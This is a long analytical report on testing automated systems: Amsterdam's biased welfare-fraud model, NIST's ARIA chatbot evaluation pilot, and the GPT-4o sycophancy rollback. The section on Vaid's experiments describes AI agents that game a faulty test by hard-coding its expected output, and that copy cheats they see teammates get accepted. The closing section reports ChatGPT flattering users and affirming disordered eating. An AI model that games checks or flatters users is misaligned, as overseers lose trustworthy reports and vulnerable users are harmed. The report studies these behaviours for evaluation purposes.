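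The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that represents welfare recipients and includes some of them, opposed the experiment. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and in response to its comments they used fewer variables and dropped age. After six months, the council refused to take any further part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop. It argued that running everybody through an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had no veto, and the city carried on.

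### Choosing a measure of fairness

To test for bias, the city first had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports compares four measures, with these results for the original model:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
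| False positive rate | What share of the group's innocent applicants did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the people it flagged were innocent? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

"Innocent" here means that the application did not warrant investigation. By the false discovery rate, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. By every other measure, it was harder on the non-Dutch. The arithmetic behind this contradiction is short:

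false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate = share innocent × false positive rate

The model wrongly flagged 13.7% of Dutch applicants (34.6% × 39.6%). Dividing that by the false positive rate of 25.9% shows that 53% of Dutch applicants were innocent, and the same calculation gives 40% for non-Dutch applicants. When the share of innocent people differs between two groups, the share flagged, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate cannot all be equal across them unless the model never flags an innocent person. Lighthouse concludes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. That is too strong, because a more accurate model could narrow several of the gaps at once, though it could not close them all.

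The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This aim is sensible, but it doesn't give innocent people equal treatment. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7% in these data, the model would still have flagged 34% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 26% of innocent Dutch ones. The difference would probably be smaller among ordinary applicants, most of whom are innocent whatever their nationality.

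### From the first test to the live pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before automating a task.

| Stage | Whom the screening wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
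| Original model | Non-Dutch nationals (30% more often than Dutch); non-Western nationals (almost twice as often as Western); men (14% more often than women) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Western and non-Western nationals almost equal; full-time parents at a greater disadvantage than before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (22% more often than men); Dutch nationals |

The city tried to correct the bias against migrants by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. It gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among innocent cases. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion, which the model could otherwise learn indirectly from details such as a person's housing situation.

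This worked on the test data, and internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the disparity grew for full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city missed this because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model with equal totals across groups could still be unfair to combinations of groups, such as migrant women.

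The live pilot ran for about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check was meant to send fewer people to investigators than caseworkers had, but it sent more, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would be consistent with the high share of suspicious cases in the training data. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and nobody has established its cause.

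It is also unclear how directly the model was compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the model was compared with caseworkers' earlier results for different applicants.

The 1,600 applications were also a small sample for measuring bias. As a hypothetical example, suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. If the rate were 22% higher among women, the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Even if the model had no tendency to treat men and women differently, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot out of six. The 22% gap is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself, although Lighthouse also found a substantial gap between Dutch and immigrant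 applicants.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and some colleagues wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify such a biased algorithm. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it, based on test results from before the pilot, as better than staff at judging applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

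### Five traps, and how many Amsterdam fell into

Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit, called abstraction, makes much technical work on fairness ineffective, because fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts, employers and welfare offices, and not of the software they use. They describe five "traps" that result from abstraction. Amsterdam is a demanding test of their argument because the city took more precautions than most.

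The *formalism trap*, which means treating fairness as only a formula, fits best. People also understand fairness as a matter of procedure and context, and they continue to argue about it. Selbst and colleagues accept that somebody must choose between conflicting formulas, and they want that choice to depend on the social setting. The city did roughly that when it reasoned from the harm of needless investigations. Its mistake came later, when it treated meeting the formula as enough to settle the question. De Koning said of the reweighted model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." Selbst and colleagues call this rhetorical closure, in which people declare a problem solved after redefining it as one they can solve. The Participation Council had already objected to the scoring of every applicant, a different problem that equal error rates could not solve.

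The *framing trap* is leaving out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair. For example, a court's risk score may come with a guarantee of equal treatment, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the score only some of the time. Amsterdam's case partly fits this trap. The city planned for the staff who would handle the flags, but its chosen measure counted every wrongful flag the same, whether an employee dismissed it after a quick look or an investigator turned up at the applicant's door.

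Amsterdam built Smart Check from its own records for its own applicants, so the city avoided the *portability trap* of moving a tool from one social setting to another. The past investigations differed from ordinary applications, but that is distribution shift, which Selbst and colleagues consider narrower than a change of social setting.

It is unclear whether Amsterdam fell into the *ripple effect trap*, which means overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in the city, feared that officers would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. Such ripple effects would probably take longer to appear than the three months of the pilot.

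The *solutionism trap* is to start from the technology and never ask whether the problem needs it. Critics of Smart Check suggested alternatives. City council member Elisabeth IJmker recalled a colleague's suggestion to spend the money on more staff for personal contact, and de Zwart proposed an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city heard the council's objections and went ahead, which fits the trap. But it was not fully caught in the trap, because it later gave up the project instead of asking for a second version. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again.

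Even the traps that fit this case do not explain the pilot's results very well. A low threshold and unrepresentative training cases are ordinary statistical faults that a team with a narrow technical view could have found. The traps are more useful for explaining why the Participation Council wanted the city to stop in March 2022, two months before the first test results.

### Carrying out an impact assessment

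An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may affect and how, usually made before the system is used. Amsterdam used the Dutch government's human rights assessment for algorithms, known by its Dutch initials, IAMA. The English version, from the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, is *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022). The organisation that wants the algorithm assembles a team that includes a project leader, a lawyer, a developer and someone who knows the work in question. The team discusses 57 questions in four parts and records its answers and reasons.

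In the first part, the team must name the problem, explain why it needs an algorithm and state an aim precise enough to measure later. Amsterdam had such an aim, fewer investigations with more of them justified, which made the failure easy to recognise. The second part covers the data and the algorithm. A team assessing Smart Check should notice here that the training cases came from past suspicions. The third part covers use: what staff will do with a flag, how the organisation will evaluate the results and what it will tell the public.

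In the last part, the rights assessment, the team identifies which fundamental rights the algorithm would infringe, finds the relevant laws, judges how serious the interference is and decides whether the purpose justifies it. For a welfare model, these rights would include privacy and equal treatment. If the purpose doesn't justify the interference, the team looks for safeguards or alternatives and repeats the process.

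The ministry's form lists citizens' panels and interest groups only for the opening part, as "possibly" involved. They have no listed role in judging how serious an interference is, though they may know the most about it. Amsterdam therefore went beyond the form when it consulted the Participation Council.

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) evaluated for the interior ministry how well organisations fill in the form, reading ten completed assessments with 570 answers in all. Four were of high quality. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. Too many teams wrote from the organisation's point of view instead of that of the citizens it might affect. The ministry had invited dozens of organisations, but only five sent documents. These may have been the ones most confident of their work, so the typical assessment may be worse. Blijden and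 colleagues checked only whether the answers addressed the questions, not whether they were true.

Organisations were more positive about the form in interviews. All of them said it had started ethical discussions, which had happened much less before, if at all. *FRAIA in action* (2024), by Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, tried the form on 15 government algorithms. Its participants also ended up pleasantly surprised after starting out sceptical, but they often didn't know when an answer was good enough. A streamlined second version of the form, the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), appeared in February 2026. Organisations do not have to revise assessments they made with the first version.

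Soon part of this work will be compulsory. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* gives the text of the EU rule, under which public bodies and some private ones must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts some systems that control access to public services as high-risk, and Smart Check would probably have been one of them. The assessment must describe:

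- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The organisation then sends the results to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act. The organisation must update the information when it considers that something on the list has changed. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission is inviting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

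Article 27 omits one important question that the Dutch form includes, which is why the organisation needs an algorithm at all. It also does not require a pilot or a conversation with the people affected. The organisation decides for itself when its assessment is out of date, and Amsterdam's register entry gives reason to doubt that organisations will do this well.

### What an assessment on paper could predict

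Anyone who compared the training cases with ordinary applications could have foreseen that Smart Check might flag too many people, and that learning from old suspicions was risky. An assessment can also show whom mistakes would harm, and whether searching for fraud is worthwhile when about 97% of applications are not fraudulent. The council made that argument in 2022 without needing data from the model.

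The city could not have predicted the reversal from any list of questions. Its correction held up in testing, but in the pilot the model made errors against Dutch nationals and women. Paper assessments and offline tests, like the accuracy studies of the sepsis alarm, cover only the cases and routines that somebody has already recorded. More detailed instructions may help a little. Blijden and colleagues recommended guidance on specific subjects such as bias, and Digital Government, the Dutch government's English-language site, reports that a technical agreement on managing bias in profiling algorithms became available in July 2026. But a city would still need a trial on live applications to learn how its model behaves on them.

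### Whether the assessment worked

On one reading, the pilot did its job. The city found the fault after three months and 1,600 applications, whereas the childcare scandal lasted six years. De Koning had described the attitude from the start as seeing whether the model would work, and officials stopped when it didn't. This is a fair defence of the pilot, but less so of the earlier steps, because the bias tests, the outside reviewers and the human rights assessment had all let the model through. The pilot also involved real applicants, whom investigators could question because of a mistaken flag.

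The recipients' representatives say the city should never have built the system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said its members had distrusted the plan from the start, and that possible discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" they opposed the pilot. The pilot's results support that concern. Their other objection, that scoring every applicant to find a few fraudsters is disproportionate, would apply even to a model that made no distinction between men and women or between Dutch and foreign applicants.

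Caseworkers already look at every application and have biases of their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the pilot was also a decision to return to them. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council has always said so. But Berkers compares the model with the caseworkers, and a better version of Smart Check might have been an improvement on them. Van der Vliet compares it with what the council wanted, a city that trusts recipients more and concentrates on the rising cost of living, and even an accurate model would move the city away from that.

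That question was political, and the city should have settled it before testing anything. Yet members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Amsterdam has since gone back to relying on its caseworkers. It promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times.

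## The US government's pilot of testing AI with people

Amsterdam learned how its model behaved by using it on welfare applicants, whose income was at stake. NIST, the US standards agency, has piloted a way to test AI with people without that risk. In its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, testers use a chatbot for an everyday task or try to make it misbehave, and annotators then check the conversations for problems. The pilot was small and its tasks were harmless, but NIST published enough figures to show how much a test with people can differ from a test of the software alone.

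### Three layers of evaluation

ARIA puts into practice some ideas that researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, had already set out. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers, each broader than the last. Capability evaluation tests what a model or system can do, without studying its users. Human interaction evaluation studies the people who use the system or see its output. Systemic impact evaluation examines effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

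Their main example is misinformation. At the capability layer, a tester can put a fixed list of questions to a chatbot and count the false answers. The count doesn't show how many people will be misled, because some falsehoods, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, convince nobody. Whether people believe something depends on who they are, where they see it and whether a label marks it as synthetic, so the second layer requires studies with people. The third layer covers effects such as a general loss of trust in the news, which depend partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts.

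A case from May 2023 involves all three. An AI-generated image of an explosion circulated widely on Twitter, several news outlets wrongly reported an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market fell briefly. A capability test could have shown beforehand that a program can produce a convincing picture of an explosion, but not that journalists would believe it or that investors would react to their reports.

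The layers have no sharp boundaries, and evaluators don't have to finish one before starting the next. But some layers are much easier to test than others. A computer can run a capability test overnight. Studies of human interaction need participants, and studies of systemic impact need a pilot like Amsterdam's, a forecast, or an assessment after release. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that a small pilot can miss effects that appear only with mass adoption.

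### What developers and outsiders report

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, while only four tested audio and none tested video. Most were capability tests, and the team found few or no evaluations for several kinds of harm. Coverage was limited even for popular subjects. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 14 examined the link between gender and occupation, while few examined religion, age or disability. The survey predates most of the systems people use today.

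In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) later studied what developers and outsiders publish about the social effects of AI models. They examined 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A source scored 0 on a subject if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result.

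Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the team gathered its sources. It found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so nearly all of them had something to report, but it counted developers' reports even if they contained no evaluation. The scores also measure how thoroughly a test is described, so a bad test can still score high.

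Developers' average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. These averages cover only four models in 2022 and eleven in 2025, but reporting also declined when Reuel and colleagues compared successive models from the same company. One developer told them that the environment "has become a touchy subject". Another said that the company downplayed bias in the current political climate. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the people who label and moderate content, such as the Kenyan workers who read abusive text for OpenAI. Outsiders can do little to fill that gap because the developers have the records.

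Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on where and how people use a model, so even a perfect score on all seven subjects would leave most of the second and third layers unaddressed.

### How the ARIA pilot worked

According to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), five organisations submitted seven chatbot applications to the pilot, each for one or more of three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet and preferences, and in Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel information.

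NIST (2025) uses these mild tasks as substitutes for more serious ones. A spoiler represents private or dangerous information that a system should withhold. An unsuitable recipe represents the risks of personalisation, including harmful bias, and an invented landmark represents falsehoods that a model states confidently. Each scenario has a guardrail, a rule about what the application may tell the user or must withhold. An application can break the rule by revealing too much or withholding too much, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss the series at all also fails.

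The applications went through three kinds of test. For *model testing*, usually a single engineer ran a fixed script. The Meal Planner script contains repeated requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, with versions for a vegetarian, a budget under $50, someone with nut allergies and a coeliac patient. One request includes the phrase "the more raw, the better".

In *red teaming*, testers tried to break the guardrails, for instance by getting the application to describe a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards they reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort this took. Effort matters because a weakness that takes an expert an afternoon to exploit is less dangerous than one anybody can find in a minute. Weidinger and colleagues therefore count red teaming as partly a study of human interaction.

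In *field testing*, people first chatted about any topic they liked, then used the application for the scenario until they felt they had what they needed. They could plan their own meals and trips. They also filled out a questionnaire on, among other things, whether the information was helpful and complete, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

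Seven annotators then read the 508 conversations and recorded 1,582 annotations. They noted, for example, whether the application had broken its guardrail and whether its information was out of date.

### From answers to a score

Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division behind ARIA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system. NIST still calculates one, but it publishes the whole calculation as a tree so readers can trace the number back to the answers. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and gives three examples. The method converts each answer to a number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk.

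Application A, a travel planner built on a proprietary model, shows how the scoring works. In the model test, the annotators' answers to five questions scored 0, 0, 3.00, 0 and 0.62, which average 0.72. An engineer ran the script, so there were no testers' opinions to add. In the red-team test, the annotators' labels averaged 3.52 and the red teamers' own answers averaged 2.24, giving a mean of 2.88. NIST calculated the field score in the same way, except that it used the median of the field testers' answers instead of the mean. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores, so A gets 2.88.

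| | A: travel | B: television | C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model test** (annotators only) | **0.72** | **2.29** | **6.30** |
| Red team, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red team, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red-team test** | **2.88** | **3.55** | **3.39** |
| Field, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field test** | **2.36** | **4.29** | **2.80** |
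| **Overall (highest test score)** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

Using the highest score is cautious, because a good result on one test can't offset a bad result on another. It also makes a large difference to the overall scores, which would have been 1.99, 3.38 and 4.16 if NIST had averaged the three tests.

Application B's score depends on using the median of its field testers' scores rather than the mean. Their answers to five questions scored 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, which gives a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, B's field score would drop from 4.29 to 3.46, and its overall score would be the red-team figure of 3.55. The three scores of 5.00 correspond to the middle of a seven-point scale, so the typical tester was neutral about whether B was helpful, complete and satisfying.

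Greenberg and colleagues describe B's result as a potential for "moderate" risk, but NIST itself defines risk as a combination of probability and consequences, and users' lukewarm reactions are not a close measure of that. The pilot also weighted the questions within each group equally, so an unhelpful answer could raise the score as much as a broken guardrail. For a meal planner, a missed nut allergy should surely count for more than a long-winded recipe. NIST says it will look into weighting the questions.

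### Why the scores are not a ranking

NIST warns against comparing the three columns, because each covers a different application doing a different task. C's score of 6.30 may mean that C is a poor chatbot, or only that meal planning is harder than travel planning. The scores also have no margins of error, so it is unclear how much they would change with other testers.

Even if the tasks had been the same, the method would not rank these applications. Greenberg and colleagues propose a mathematical rule under which one application counts as less risky than another only if it scores no higher at any point in the tree. None of the three pairs meets this condition. For example, A has a lower overall score than B, but A scored 3.33 and B scored 0 on field testers' judgments of whether the application had broken its rule.

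### What people added to the model tests

It is more useful to compare the three scores for each application. A and B each got their lowest score in the model test. If NIST had run only that test, A would have scored 0.72 instead of 2.88 and looked almost free of problems, and B would have scored 2.29 instead of 4.29. C would still have scored 6.30, but NIST would not have known that it scored much lower in the tests with people, at 3.39 and 2.80.

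B came with guardrails against spoilers, and its field testers didn't complain of spoilers, but they were unenthusiastic about how helpful and complete its answers were. A filter that blocks too much would produce this pattern, although a weak model might too. The scripted model test for this scenario, three questions about the series *Friends*, could not measure whether viewers got what they wanted.

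For C, Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. The field testers may have missed problems that annotators would notice, C may have handled scripted prompts badly, or the script may not have resembled how people plan meals.

The published scores allow a rough check of the first explanation, because annotators also rated the field testers' conversations. They gave these 3.56, while the testers themselves gave 2.03. The testers may well have missed some problems, though the two groups answered different questions. But 3.56 is still far below the 6.30 that annotators gave the scripted conversations. On the single question of whether the application had broken its guardrail, C scored 5.33 in the model test and 2.50 in the field. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from chance or from the script, which asked for meat as raw as possible, a request few people planning a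 barbecue would make. Greenberg and colleagues note that C's high scores rest on small samples.

The script is still useful. A question about nut allergies is worth asking even if none of the field testers had a nut allergy, since some future user will. The script tests what the application does when somebody makes a particular request, while the field test shows what happens in ordinary use.

### The limits of the pilot

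The three published trees draw on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions. These numbers are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. A fault that affects one user in a hundred would affect 10,000 people if a product had a million users. If each of 19 testers uses the application once, the chance that none of them encounters such a fault is 0.99 to the power of 19, or about 83%. NIST would need about 300 testers for each application to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

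The annotators' judgements are uncertain too. Four of them judged whether a guardrail had been broken. In the first set of 964 records, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell in 111 cases. The other 223 records have no answer because an earlier question had already ruled it out. Yes made up 29% of the clear answers. NIST also reports a smaller "calibrated" set of 267 answers, in which the share was 18%. Calibration usually means that annotators first agree on how to apply a question. The two sets may cover different conversations, so the figures are not a clean measure of disagreement, but they suggest that the number of violations depends heavily on how annotators read the rule.

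The scores for superfluous information look odd. All three applications scored exactly 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three chatbots doing different jobs are unlikely to get such similar scores by chance. Something they had in common, perhaps the way NIST handled missing answers, probably determined these scores, which still count towards the totals.

The mild scenarios let NIST ask ordinary people to attack a chatbot without showing them anything dangerous, but they also limit what NIST can conclude from the results. Developers put far more effort into blocking instructions for weapons than into blocking the ending of a television series, and someone who wants a weapon will try harder than a tester who wants a spoiler. A good score on TV Spoilers is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot would withhold weapons instructions from someone determined to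 get them. The testers also had little to lose, so they may not have behaved as real users would. A parent cooking for a child with an allergy might check the ingredients more carefully than a tester does, or might be too tired to check them at all.

Finally, the pilot didn't cover the systemic layer, so it couldn't show what happens to restaurants, travel agents or public knowledge when millions of people use such applications. Because the testing consisted of separate sessions, it also couldn't detect effects that build up over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

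### NIST's guidance since the pilot

On 18 September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which draws on this experience to set out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for organisations that want to run their own. The programme does not certify products.

In August, NIST released a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The draft describes a four-stage method for designing a set of tests around an organisation's own objectives. Public comments closed on 6 October. A separate NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers tests that run without people.

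Tests based on the organisation's objectives are relevant to whoever pays for them, but they cover a harm only if someone inside the organisation has thought of it. Amsterdam's objectives were fewer and better investigations, and a test based on them would not have addressed the Participation Council's objection to scoring every applicant.

The White House's July 2025 instruction to drop misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework may soon shorten the list of harms that American organisations are likely to think of. Companies can still test for problems in these areas. But Reuel and colleagues found developers reporting less than before on subjects including bias and environmental costs, and the instruction removes one more reason to report them.

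The instruction applies to the framework, not to ARIA. The pilot report, published four months later, still describes Meal Planner as a substitute for risks such as harmful bias, and Pathfinder still tests for confident falsehoods. NIST can evidently still measure some of these problems under other names, but that is less helpful to an outsider who searches the framework for "misinformation" and doesn't find it.

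### Testing AI agents in groups

Weidinger and colleagues considered systemic effects difficult to test before release. However, one effect that arises in groups of AI agents has turned out to be quite easy to test, because the group consists of software. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, and companies increasingly run them in teams. The AI developer Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could outnumber those between people before anyone understands how to make the agents' interactions go well.

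In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reports 17 experiments on whether agents learn to cheat from each other. The experiments used six models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty automatic test that every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions not to use special tricks to get past the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected.

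Vaid did most of the work with one OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. He then put agents into teams with a shared file where they could read their teammates' code and see whether the automatic test had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model was the same in each case, so testing single agents would have given very little information about how the team would behave.

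The team's rules influenced cheating even before any agent had cheated. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when he gave them that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated when he removed it from their instructions. An organisation could write such a sentence without thinking of it as a safety decision.

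Vaid also tried several safeguards:

- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file cheated themselves.
- A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
- After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the file had no labels. If the file showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still did.

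A warning therefore works much better before the system approves the cheat. Vaid's experimental finding concerns the order of steps in an organisation, much like the timing questions in the hazard analysis of the sepsis alarm.

In the largest experiment, he built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. The share ended at 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, even though their networks also contained a planted cheater. The spread of cheating therefore depends on the task as well as on an agent's neighbours, so 44% is not a general rate.

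Behavior also varies by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, because in another 2026 study that Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. All his tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often a first cheat occurs in a real company's team of agents is still unknown.

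These experiments cover only a small part of the systemic layer. They include no customers, managers or competitors, and they can't measure how much the cheating would harm anyone. But they show that an evaluator can change one feature of a group at a time and measure the effect, which is rarely possible with a city or an economy.

### Whether such testing is too slow and expensive

Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues issued the draft plan for the pilot, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, in June 2024. NIST expected to run the tests that autumn, according to an interview by AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics. The report came out in November 2025, 17 months after the plan. Developers now replace models within months, so the model behind application A was probably obsolete by the time its score of 2.88 was published.

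This is a serious objection to the scores but a weaker one to the method, because much of the delay came from doing everything for the first time. NIST had to write the scenarios, scripts and questionnaires, and it decided which questions would count towards the score only after the testing. It now plans to choose the questions before testing, which will save time and remove the suspicion that the results influenced the choice. The *ARIA Design Document* says that NIST also plans to publish anonymised conversations, which other researchers could use without recruiting anyone.

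Testing AI with people will remain expensive. Weidinger and colleagues say that experiments with human participants take a lot of time, labour and money, and Greenberg and colleagues list the upfront investment as a drawback of their own method. Simulated users would be cheaper, but in 2023 Weidinger and colleagues thought them too immature to support responsible decisions. Models have improved enormously since then, but somebody would still have to compare the simulated users with real ones, and repeat the comparison when either changed.

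The pilot gives no evidence that automated tests are wrong in a predictable way that would let developers run only those tests and correct the results. The model test score was 2.16 points below the red-team score for application A and 2.91 points above it for application C, so no fixed correction would have worked for both. The pattern may be partly chance, because the pilot covered only three applications and used small samples.

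A reasonable compromise is to run automated tests on every new version and test with people when something changes that a script can't detect, such as a new group of users, a new task or a redesigned screen. Vaid's kind of experiment belongs with the automated tests, since it needs no human participants and a developer can repeat it for each model. A hospital or welfare office that will use one system for years can afford a field test lasting several months. A small company that updates its chatbot every few weeks can't recruit 300 testers each time. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily pay for them, and a rare fault in its system would affect the most people.

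## ChatGPT, flattery and emotional dependence

Developers also find it hard to catch harm that builds up over months of conversation, which NIST's pilot could not detect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

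Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, agreeing with users or praising them when they don't deserve it. It can be merely annoying, but the new version of ChatGPT also endorsed people's doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them.

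### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened. The company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and complaints had made the problem clear. Staff responded that night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

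OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covers | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Included no test for sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model behaves when experienced staff talk to it | Some felt that something was slightly off |
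| A/B test | Ratings and usage among a small number of users who get the new version | Users liked it |

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should delay a model with good metrics. It released the model, and later called this "the wrong call". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

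The decision is easier to criticise now than it was then. A vague feeling that something is off is weak evidence, since testers may well feel the same about many harmless updates. But the A/B test was weak evidence too. It measured whether people liked the new version, and people tend to like flattery, so a good result was likely whether or not the model was sycophantic.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test that could stop the release of a model that broke this rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

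After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add such a test. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the evidence is only qualitative. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

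### How training on approval produces flattery

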